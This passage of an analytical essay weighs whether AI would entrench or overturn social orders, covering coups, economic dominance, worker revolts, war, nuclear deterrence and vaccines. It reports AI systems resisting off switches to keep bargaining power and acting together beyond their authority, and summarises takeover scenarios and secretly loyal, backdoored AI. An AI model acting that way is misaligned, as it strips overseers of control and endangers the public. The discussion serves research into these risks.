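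The evidence so far is mixed. Progress sped up in September 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier types of model had gained only 6 points a year. The average delay for open models was four months in early 2026, up from Epoch AI's estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. That slightly favours lock-in, although the first period includes a year of the faster progress. But in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, a level that American models had first passed in March. The delay was just over four months, close to the shortest that Epoch had recorded for China.

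## The view that AI would bring one last overturning and then none

AI could also overturn today's orders once and then protect whatever replaced them. Researchers have described several ways this might happen: a coup, one country's economy outgrowing all the others, AI systems taking power from people, or a revolt by workers whose jobs AI had taken. For any of these to be the last overturning, AI would have to cause it and then make the winners safer than past rulers have been. AI might make a coup quite likely without making the new ruler hard to depose.

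The upheaval might come quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade and to bring one hard-to-reverse decision after another. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours.

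### Coups without accomplices

Coup plotters normally need the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or give the plot away. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need, so that a tiny group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. They describe three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** A president or general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey him personally, whatever the law says. He can do this openly, by presenting it as a way to save money or to keep up with a rival army.
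- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project trains systems that appear to serve their buyers but really serve him. Military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government after the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could build up their power for some time before doing anything that looked like a coup.

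A coup of this kind would take power from an elected government or ruling party, and the winner would probably be someone already near the top, such as a head of state, a general or an AI executive. The new ruler could let compliant owners keep their property, so the coup would not necessarily reduce inequality of wealth.

An AI army that obeyed one man might make the next coup harder, because later plotters could not recruit it. But it could also create a new weakness. Turning a human army requires winning over many people separately, whereas someone who stole the authority to command an AI army might get all of it at once.

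The main institutional checks would have to work before the coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of having sold systems secretly loyal to the same plotter. A government with one supplier faces a 10 per cent risk. With three independent suppliers providing equal shares, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 3 per cent, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27 per cent. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal systems can defeat the disloyal ones.

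Courts and parliaments might react too slowly to stop a coup already under way. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to a century of normal progress with everyone awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. They suggest acting early, for instance by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies.

Holding power could be harder than seizing it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to take power for them, and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time. Misaligned systems could then keep the power for themselves. Even loyal systems would not protect the new ruler from foreign states, so a coup could prevent later upheavals only if the country was already dominant or later became so.

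### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone. Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

As in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent while both countries grow exponentially at the same rate. AI could change this by letting a country turn output directly into more labour, in the form of chips and robots. A bigger economy could then grow faster as well as producing more. In a simple version, output grows in proportion to its own square:

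$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}.$$

With $k = 1$ and starting outputs of 1.1 and 1, the two countries develop as follows.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

This stylised model cannot hold for long, because its formula gives the leader infinite output at a time of about 0.91. Something would have to slow growth before then.

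The follower always reaches a given level of output one eleventh of a time unit after the leader, though. If the follower starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, one unit is about 33 years, so the lag is about three years. The gap in output becomes huge only because so much growth happens in those three years. If the leader then hit a physical limit and stopped growing, the follower would reach the same limit about three years later.

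To keep its lead, the country would need to take something its rivals could not later produce themselves. Forethought suggests the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that briefly had 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system and keep that share after its rivals' technology caught up. A country with 60 per cent might be able to claim nearly everything, but the essay leaves open whether claiming resources in space would work that way.

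Growth might not accelerate like this. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains that growth accelerated for most of the past 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose, and together they raised output further. That ended in the late 19th century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI workers could restore the link between output and labour. But *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of nine counterarguments, concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Regulation and physical bottlenecks are among the main uncertainties.

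The model may also fail if countries trade, because trading partners grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world combined. One country might reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar increase during the AI transition would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

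No country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. But if ending trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, the leading country would keep its share of world output. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can often reproduce an invention for much less than it cost to discover, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model with training techniques that American companies had developed. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots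 would then be in Germany.

A government could forbid such sales, but this would make its own companies poorer. Davidson thinks a ban would need a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had taken power in a coup and automated the government. He thinks it more likely that an alliance led by the United States would extend existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

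A commenter on the LessWrong crosspost of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying once AI systems have replaced the human staff of AI companies, because no people would be left to leak secrets or spy. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

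That is a large proviso, and Davidson's essay sets military responses aside. In the model, the leader's output is less than twice the follower's at time 0.8. About three years later, on the same 3 per cent assumption, it is 11 times the follower's. Rivals would have a strong reason to act early, while they were still nearly equal, and little time to act if they waited until the gap was obvious.

If the leader succeeded, governments and owners elsewhere would lose influence, although they might keep their property and even get richer. The leading country's own elite could keep its position. Whether later resets became harder would depend on whether the winners stayed together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and after seven such rounds only two people would be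 left. He replies that a shared ideology might hold the winners together and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The reply about governments is persuasive for a single country, but it does not apply to an alliance, which he considers the more likely winner.

A company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that an AI company has \$1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals match its AI. To surpass the roughly \$400 trillion of capital elsewhere, it would have to double its own every month. He originally expected a doubling to take about a year at that stage, but later added that he had come to find faster growth more plausible.

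### AI systems taking power

Misaligned AI systems might take power from people altogether. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers AI that is about as powerful as humanity and has conflicting goals. He leaves out vastly stronger AI, since it could win without considering how people would respond.

Enemies usually do better by making a deal than by fighting, because war destroys some of what they want. But Goldstein argues that people and AI would find deals unusually difficult. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war. People who believed that AI could never be more than a docile tool would expect certain victory and see no reason to bargain. Some of the most important disputes would also be about power itself, since AI systems would weaken their position in every later negotiation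 by agreeing to keep an off switch, and people would weaken theirs by letting the systems improve themselves.

AI systems would also have to act together. Goldstein suggests that they might begin with strikes against the companies that used them, then pool money for research, and eventually tax one another to pay for a police force. They could also fight a civil war without any government of their own. If they won such a war in a weak state, they could turn that state into an AI state. In July 2026 AI agents did act together outside their authority, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August. This does not show that they wanted to rule or could have held power against a state.

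A war between people and AI might not settle anything. If both sides limited the fighting, each would survive and could fight again. Goldstein worries that they would fail to find limits, because people often settle on ones that both sides recognise, such as sparing cities or stopping at a border, and AI systems may have neither. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that holds back while the other does not gets nothing, and the other gets 0.3. If a side thinks that its opponent will hold back with probability $q$, it should hold back too only if

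$$0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1-q),$$

which means only if $q$ is more than one half. Two sides that both preferred a limited war could therefore fight a total one because neither trusted the other enough.

If AI won a total war, every human order would end. People would then have little chance of causing another reset. But Goldstein's argument applies to a group of different AI systems as well as to a single one, and a group could divide over what it had won. A limited war could leave an AI state among human ones. That would add a new rival and probably lead to more wars.

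In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without any attack. They point out that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need their work. About 60 per cent of American output has gone to labour for over a century, and household spending has made up roughly 70 per cent of output in recent decades. Governments have extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

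Competition could remove this dependence step by step. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that handed decisions to AI. As wages fell, households would buy less of what the economy produced, and governments would raise more of their revenue from AI profits than from workers. Governments would also automate their security forces, partly to keep up with other states, which would weaken the threat of revolution. AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people.

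This would overturn the existing order without a shock, and nobody would need to plan it. Aligning each AI system with its makers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. In the milder version, people remain rich but lose their say over the direction of the economy and the government. In the worst version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be permanent because even the cruellest regimes of the past needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government and an economy that ran without people could continue even if people were ruined.

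That is a good reason to think people would find it hard to regain power, but a weaker reason to expect the system that replaced them to be stable. In this account, rivalry between companies and between states pushes people out, and that rivalry would continue after they had gone. AI-run states could still conquer one another, and AI-run companies could still fail. Gradual disempowerment might therefore be the last reset in which people had anything to lose, but more resets could follow it.

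### Revolts by displaced workers

People might not accept being pushed out. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out the resistance that could reduce it. He argues that workers have often organised against disruptive technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.

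He imagines a similar conflict over AI, in which "anti-AI radicals" who had lost jobs, status or independence would oppose "AI-loyalists", the owners of AI companies and the many workers and businesses that depended on them. The radicals might be better organised than the Luddites because AI threatens skilled professionals too. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules about how AI is used, and a few activists have held hunger strikes against frontier development.

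The revolt could begin before AI can replace most workers. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and Jedlička argues that expectations about AI could cause upheaval in the same way. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause by anticipating vastly more capable AI. An early revolt would be more likely to succeed, since strikers have more power while employers still need them.

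Whether later resets could still happen would depend on who won and what they did with AI. If the radicals stopped AI development, the tools for a permanent order might never exist, and wars, revolutions and collapses could continue much as before. If they seized the AI companies and kept the systems running, they would become the new rulers and could use AI against the next revolt. If they lost, the owners of AI would be stronger. Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the status quo, delay change for decades or even set a society's path permanently.

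Jedlička's historical cases show that people resist new machines, but they are poor evidence that resistance stops the machines. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. He offers the cases as a guide to what might happen, not as a forecast, and gives no probabilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* also has a reply, that automated security forces could make revolt hopeless. Jedlička objects that a long quiet period would not prove revolt hopeless, since revolutions have often surprised even their participants.

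He also expects the conflict to differ between countries. European welfare states may be better able to compensate people who lose their jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party has more control over how companies deploy AI and what the public hears about it. A revolt that stopped AI in one country would therefore not stop it everywhere, and could leave that country poorer and weaker than a rival whose government had suppressed its own protesters.

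## War and automated armies

War has overturned entrenched orders from inside, when governments that needed millions of soldiers raised taxes on the rich, gave more people the vote and built welfare states. It has also overturned them from outside, when foreign armies removed the governments they defeated. Automated forces could free rulers from needing their own people's help in a war, but a foreign army can still defeat and remove a ruler who has no human soldiers.

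### What rulers gave up to raise mass armies

*Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) compares top income tax rates in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013. It counts a war as a mass mobilisation if at least 2 per cent of the population serves in the military (Russell Sage Foundation, *The Conscription of Wealth*). Such a war was associated with a rise of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate, depending on the statistical model. Giving all men the vote had no clear effect on the rate.

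Top income tax rates rose abruptly during the First World War. The American rate went from 7 to 77 per cent, and France, which had no national income tax until 1915, raised its rate from 2 to 50 per cent by 1919, according to figures that Michigan Radio quotes from the pair's earlier work. Taxes on poorer people also rose, but much less. In Britain, taxes of all kinds took 8 per cent of a £10,000 income in 1913 and 42.5 per cent in 1918. On an income of £200, they rose from 4 to about 8 per cent.

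Scheve and Stasavage think the reason was fairness. A state that forces some citizens to risk their lives while others stay home and get rich is not treating them as equals, and taxing the rich is a way to make up for it. The order of events in Canada fits this explanation well. The finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left called for the "conscription of wealth", and an income tax bill followed in July.

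The countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most, which counts against the simpler explanation that governments taxed the rich because wars are expensive and the rich have money. Democracies also seem to have raised top tax rates more. In one model, mobilisation raised the top rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. In another, the figures were 16 and 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

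Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that comparing tax rates across countries cannot isolate the mechanism. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, conclude from a study of up to 18 countries that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. If AI made the owners of capital much richer before the next great war, governments might tax them less than in the last one, even if the war involved millions of conscripts.

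Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), found that wartime tax increases did not vanish when the wars ended. One of Scheve and Stasavage's models implies that 79 per cent of the effect on taxes survives each five-year period, so about half is left after 15 years.

The world wars changed more than taxes. Scheidel reports in VoxEU's *Inequality* that the richest 1 per cent lost close to a third of their income share, on average, across a dozen countries directly involved in the Second World War. The loss was a quarter in the United States, a third in Britain, a half in France and two-thirds in Japan. Wartime controls, inflation, bombing and a shortage of labour all contributed. The right to vote spread quickly during and just after the First World War, and the Second World War helped to create the welfare state.

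Japan shows how much of this could happen without a bargain between a government and its voters. The top 1 per cent received 20 per cent of Japanese income in 1938 and 6.4 per cent in 1945. These shares are before tax, so high tax rates did not directly lower them. *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886-2002* attributes the fall mainly to the collapse of capital income under wartime regulation and inflation. A government might impose the same regulations to run a war fought by machines.

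### How technology enlarged armies and then shrank them

Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they stayed in one place. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways removed this limit, and that missiles and guided bombs later made huge armies less useful. They collected data on the sizes of 13 great powers' armies between 1600 and 2000. The averages below are for years when a great power was at war.

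| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They then looked for breaks at three dates. They found no general jump after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, wartime armies were about 2 million larger and took in another 2.1 per cent of the population. After 1970, about when cruise missiles became practical, that share fell by 2 points, nearly reversing the earlier rise.

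The evidence about railways is good. Longer rail networks were associated with larger armies, and governments that expected a war did not generally lay more track, so larger armies are unlikely to have caused the railway building. Britain's army and navy offer a useful comparison, because trains can supply soldiers on land but are little help to ships. Between 1813 and 1917, the navy grew by a bit more than 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent.

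The evidence that precision weapons shrank armies is much weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when the data exclude both world wars. Countries with cruise missiles were not clearly less likely to conscript, either. Perhaps armies shrank because nobody fought another war on the scale of 1939–45. If so, a big enough war could bring the mass army back, unless machines could do the soldiers' work.

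Missiles replace some of the people who would have fired on the enemy, but armies still need people to hold ground, move supplies, repair equipment and operate drones. AI that could do these jobs would remove most of the remaining need for soldiers. If it also ran the munitions factories, workers at home would lack the bargaining power that labour shortages gave workers in the 1940s.

The pressure on rulers could ease long before that. If a war would once have required mobilising 3 per cent of the population and machines did a third of those jobs, mobilisation would fall to 2 per cent. That is the bottom of the range in which Scheve and Stasavage expect an effect, though it is not a sharp cutoff. In peacetime, the United States already has only about 0.4 per cent of its population on active duty, so AI would complete a decline that began without it.

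### Drones and soldiers in Ukraine

New military technology can also increase the demand for soldiers, as railways did. The war in Ukraine is the best test so far, and up to early 2025 both sides used enormous numbers of drones while continuing to recruit on a large scale. Ukraine lowered its minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in April 2024. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in 2022 and later offered volunteers large bonuses. Drones made it very dangerous to move near the front, but people still had to hold the trenches and replace the dead.

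Most of those drones had human pilots, so the war provides little evidence about machines that don't need them. But it does show that a weapon can cause a large share of the casualties without replacing the infantry.

The war in Ukraine also fits poorly with the claim that mobilisation makes governments tax the rich. Ukraine had close to 900,000 people under arms in early 2025, well over 2 per cent of its population. It had recently raised its military levy from 1.5 to 5 per cent of income, but rich and poor civilians paid the same rate, on top of a flat 18 per cent income tax. Russia, which mobilised a smaller share of its people and is far less democratic, raised its top income tax rate from 15 to 22 per cent in January 2025.

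Tax rates in Ukraine and Russia are nowhere near those of 1918. Foreign aid has paid for much of Ukraine's war effort, which may have reduced the need for new taxes. Russia's enlistment bonuses may matter more for the argument, because a volunteer who has been paid a fortune by local standards has less of a claim on everyone else's wealth than a conscript does. The largest changes may also come after a war, when soldiers return and vote.

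### Could an automated war still cost the rich?

The governments Scheve and Stasavage studied could tax workers or the rich, and they chose, for reasons of fairness, to tax the rich more. If machines did nearly all the work, there would be few wages left to tax, and a government in a desperate war would have to take the money from the owners of capital. War might then still raise taxes on the rich, out of need rather than fairness.

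Much of the money would go straight back to them, though. In the 1940s, governments spent a good deal of their revenue on the wages of soldiers and munitions workers. A government fighting an automated war would spend it on chips, drones and electricity, bought from the people who had paid the tax or others like them. A tax on war profits, such as the one Canada introduced in 1916, could recover some of it. But a ruler who didn't need the public's help would have little reason to share the proceeds with them.

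Destruction would still reduce fortunes. France lost two-thirds of its capital stock in the Second World War, and Japan lost 80 per cent of its merchant ships. Three decades of high taxes, strong unions and welfare spending kept inequality low afterwards. Without them, the rich could recover quickly. Capital might earn 20 per cent a year in a fully automated economy. At that rate, a fortune that had lost two-thirds of its value would return to its old size in about six years if its owner reinvested everything.

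### Defeat

Defeat in war can change a country's rulers, property owners and ideology at once. Germany's government ceased to exist in 1945. In the late 1940s, Stalin's and Mao's forces imposed socialism on a quarter of the world's population, although Mao was fighting a civil war. In Poland, the income share of the top 1 per cent more than halved between 1935 and 1947, then halved again by 1955. Japan's emperor kept his throne, but the occupiers rewrote the constitution and broke up the great landed estates. Incomes had already become much more equal before they arrived, so defeat did less to reduce inequality than to change who governed the country.

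A ruler can often survive losing a war if the winner stops at the border. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another 12 years. He fell in 2003, within weeks of the start of an invasion that reached Baghdad. Defeat can also topple a ruler whose capital is still out of the enemy's reach, but the German emperor fell this way in November 1918 only because his own sailors and soldiers mutinied. Loyal machines would protect a ruler from mutiny, but not from an army strong enough to destroy them.

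Automated armies might make conquest easier. Occupying a country takes many soldiers, and voters at home dislike seeing them killed. A victor with machines to police the streets could replace governments that past victors would have left alone. Each war could then be more likely to overturn an entrenched order, even if wars became rarer.

The governments at risk would mostly be weak ones. The Intelligence Curse points out that hardly anyone since Napoleon has risen to great power by winning battles, because each advance in weapons has raised the minimum industrial base that a modern army needs. If AI continues that trend, strong states will conquer weak ones and the strongest orders will be the safest, unless cheap drones give small forces the advantage.

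### Why states fight when they could make a deal

AI could also prevent wars from starting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, when a deal would save both sides the cost of the war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability $p$, and fighting would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. Then both prefer peace to war whenever A's share $x$ of the prize satisfies

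$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

If war brings any losses, some division of the disputed prize is always better for both sides than fighting. For example, if A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole prize, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of it by fighting, both do better with any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent.

Fearon answered that two problems commonly prevent a deal. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and both have reason to exaggerate. If A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 40 per cent, the gap of 0.3 exceeds their combined costs of 0.2, so no deal satisfies them both. The second is that a state may be unable to trust a promise, especially one from a rival that is getting stronger and could demand new terms later.

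Automated armies would worsen the first problem in one respect. Rulers who lost machines instead of sons and voters might see the cost of war as much lower. If each side's cost fell from 0.1 to 0.02, disagreeing by 5 percentage points about the odds of winning would be enough to rule out a deal.

AI inspectors could help by measuring each side's forces accurately and reporting only the conclusion. But some weapons work only while they are secret. A state that proved it could disable its rival's air defences with software would tell the rival what to fix. Military AI may be full of such weaknesses, so governments may be reluctant to let anyone examine it.

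Rapid shifts of power are the greater danger. Imagine a government that looks 40 years ahead. It has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but its rival is catching up, and after that its chance will be only 20 per cent. War would cost it a tenth of whatever was at stake. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 to it. The rival could offer to give up the whole prize until the balance changed, but afterwards it would concede no more than the weaker state could win by force, which is 0.2 minus 0.1. If the shift is a fraction $f$ of the way through the 40 years, peace is worth

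$$f + 0.1(1-f).$$

If the rival needs 20 years to catch up, peace is worth 0.55 and the government should wait. If AI speeds everything up tenfold, so that the rival needs only two years, peace is worth about 0.15 and the government should attack now. The faster shift changes the decision without either side becoming more aggressive or misjudging the other's strength. The tenfold speed-up in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a reason to expect shifts of roughly this speed.

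An unbreakable promise would solve the problem, since the rising state could guarantee the other a fair share for all 40 years. MacAskill's AI-enforced treaties would be such promises, and Forethought says verifying them is possible "in principle at least". But inspectors would have to check that every military system obeyed the treaty, including any that a government had hidden. Even one secret factory could matter if it could produce a new army in a few months.

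Whether states go to war could depend on whether they get the technology to verify treaties before AI upsets the balance of power between them. If they do, they might never need to fight over that balance. Otherwise, the technology would come too late for the most dangerous few years, and the winner of any war would choose the terms of the treaties.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons already protect some entrenched orders from conquest. No foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state, and the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of warheads, collapsed without being invaded. Military defeat has been an unlikely way for such governments to lose power since long before modern AI.

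This protection depends on retaliation, so it would fail if an attacker could destroy nearly all of a country's weapons first. AI might make that possible by finding submarines and mobile launchers in huge amounts of sensor data, breaking into command systems, or guiding better missile defences. A state that could do so reliably would be much closer to becoming a dominant power.

But the attacker would need to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose a country has 50 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each. It would destroy all 50 only about 8 per cent of the time, and on average two or three would survive. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each, it would miss at least one about 4 times in 10. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy, and the defender could also use AI to design decoys or notice that someone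 was tracking its submarines.

The submarines' chances of survival would be linked. A new sensor might expose an entire fleet at once, while a single flaw in the tracking software might leave it hidden. I expect even a modest chance of losing several cities would deter most governments.

A government that feared losing its deterrent might attack early, or let computers launch its missiles on warning, which would make an accidental war more likely. Such a war could destroy governments that no army could have conquered. So AI might weaken the protection that nuclear weapons give rulers even if no state ever manages a successful first strike.

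### Defence dominance

Conquest could also end if territory became much easier to hold than to take, a situation called defence dominance. MacAskill argues that borders could then stay fixed without any dominant power, provided that defenders kept this advantage until people had invented everything important.

How strong would the advantage have to be? Suppose that taking territory costs $k$ times as much as holding it. A state with a share $s$ of the world's resources could then defeat everyone else together only if

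$$s > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With $k = 3$, an aggressor would need more than 75 per cent of the world's resources to defeat everyone else, and with $k = 10$, more than 91 per cent. But it would rarely face everyone at once. A state with half the world's resources has 50 times as much as a state with 1 per cent, so the small state would be safe on its own only if attacking took more than 50 times the resources of defending. Otherwise, the small state would need allies it could rely on to fight.

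Few defensive advantages in history have lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways around them, as MacAskill acknowledges. His best candidate for a more permanent advantage is space. If star systems turned out to be very easy to defend, whoever settled them first could keep them, so the initial division would matter enormously. That division could come surprisingly early. He estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

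Frozen borders would protect states from invasion but leave their governments exposed to coups, revolts and hacking. Without the threat of invasion, which has pushed rulers to reform, a government would have less need for a productive, loyal population, even before machines replaced its soldiers.

### How far each route would close

Mass mobilisation is likely to matter less as a way of overturning entrenched orders. It was already rare before AI, and machines that could hold ground and keep themselves supplied would remove the main reason for it. The share of the population that serves in a long war between well-equipped states would help show whether this is happening. If that share stays above 2 per cent as drones come to need fewer pilots, armies still need soldiers to work with the machines, and rulers still need their people. If it falls and governments tax capital heavily anyway, the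 cost of war contributed more to such taxes in the past than Scheve and Stasavage allow.

Military defeat looks much harder to abolish. A stronger army could still destroy an automated one, and governments would have most reason to fight when AI was shifting power fastest. Conquest would end only if one power dominated, if rivals could enforce their treaties, or if defence became far cheaper than attack. An early sign would be two rival governments letting each other inspect their military AI. The inspections would have to be thorough enough to find hidden systems, without giving the inspectors the means to defeat the government they inspected.

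## Plague, faster medicine and automated labour

Disease can overturn an entrenched order even when no army threatens it. AI could prevent this by ending outbreaks early, or by replacing the workers who die so that their deaths don't overturn the order.

### What slowed the response to Ebola in 2026

In May 2026, health officials declared an Ebola outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the one behind most earlier outbreaks, and it had no approved vaccine. By the end of November, the virus had infected more than 12,000 people and killed about 6,000. The first volunteers in an efficacy trial received a vaccine designed for this virus only then, according to the Associated Press's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026).

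Designing a vaccine accounts for at most half of that delay. The American company Moderna had its own candidate in a first human trial by August, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). The remaining steps were collecting safety data, getting regulators' approval and shipping doses to a remote and violent region. AI could speed up some of the paperwork, but not a volunteer's immune response.

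Finding the patients was just as hard. Six months in, new cases were still appearing among people nobody had been monitoring, and most deaths occurred outside treatment centres, according to the Associated Press's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026). The vaccine funder CEPI has paid \$3.9 million for three projects that turn laboratory results, virus genomes and movement data into running forecasts (*New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026). Better AI should improve such forecasts, but they still couldn't include patients no clinic has seen.

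Confirmed cases rose from about 7,200 in mid-September to 12,100 at the end of November, doubling roughly every 15 weeks. A plague that could overturn an order would probably spread much faster, and the faster a disease spreads, the more a quick response matters. If 100 people have a virus and cases double every week, there will be about 800,000 cases after 13 weeks and, if nothing slows the spread, nearly 7 billion after 26. In practice people would stay at home long before that, but cutting the response from six months to three could still keep such an outbreak from becoming a catastrophe.

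The response is quickest when a vaccine is ready before the outbreak. In 2022, Uganda had an outbreak of Sudan virus, another type of Ebola. A candidate vaccine existed, but the outbreak ended before anyone could run a trial. When the virus returned in 2025, researchers vaccinated the first trial participant about a week after the first death, according to Graphic Online's *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak*.

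### Vaccines designed in advance

AI's most useful contribution might therefore be to design vaccines against diseases that have not appeared yet. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax have tried this with the group of coronaviruses that caused SARS and Covid-19. They gave a machine-learning system all the genetic sequences that surveillance programmes had collected, and it designed an antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. The aim was to cover the whole group, including variants that do not exist yet. *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* reports animal tests and notes that a single antigen is easier to manufacture than a cocktail of several.

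The vaccine's first trial, in 39 healthy people, raised no safety concerns, but the immune response was modest and varied from person to person, according to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*. Antibodies against the Delta and Omicron variants of Covid-19 rose a little, with limited activity against the original strain or the first SARS virus. All the volunteers had already had Covid vaccines, which makes the result hard to interpret. A second study of about 200 people should show more clearly how well the vaccine works.

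The same group's bird flu vaccine has done much better, though only in animals. Every mouse and ferret that received it survived exposure to a mix of variants, compared with about half of those given the type of vaccine that governments stockpile (The News International's *Study reveals AI bird flu vaccine beats stockpiled jab* (2026)). Andy Pollard, who directs the Oxford Vaccine Group and was not involved in the Cambridge work, finds the animal data fascinating but warns that years of infections have shaped human immune systems in ways that laboratory mice cannot reproduce (MyJoyOnline's *'World-first' vaccine designed by artificial intelligence*).

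By late 2026, AI had designed a vaccine that was safe in a few dozen people but had not yet been shown to protect anybody. This early result from one team is far from ending plague, but it addresses a real obstacle, the lack of a vaccine when an outbreak begins.

If the approach works, rich countries will probably benefit first. In December 2026, aid workers in Congo were already asking whether people there would be able to afford an approved Ebola vaccine. If plagues killed mainly the poor, they would leave the strongest governments and largest fortunes almost untouched.

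### Engineered pathogens

AI could also make plagues more likely by helping people create them. The best public evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

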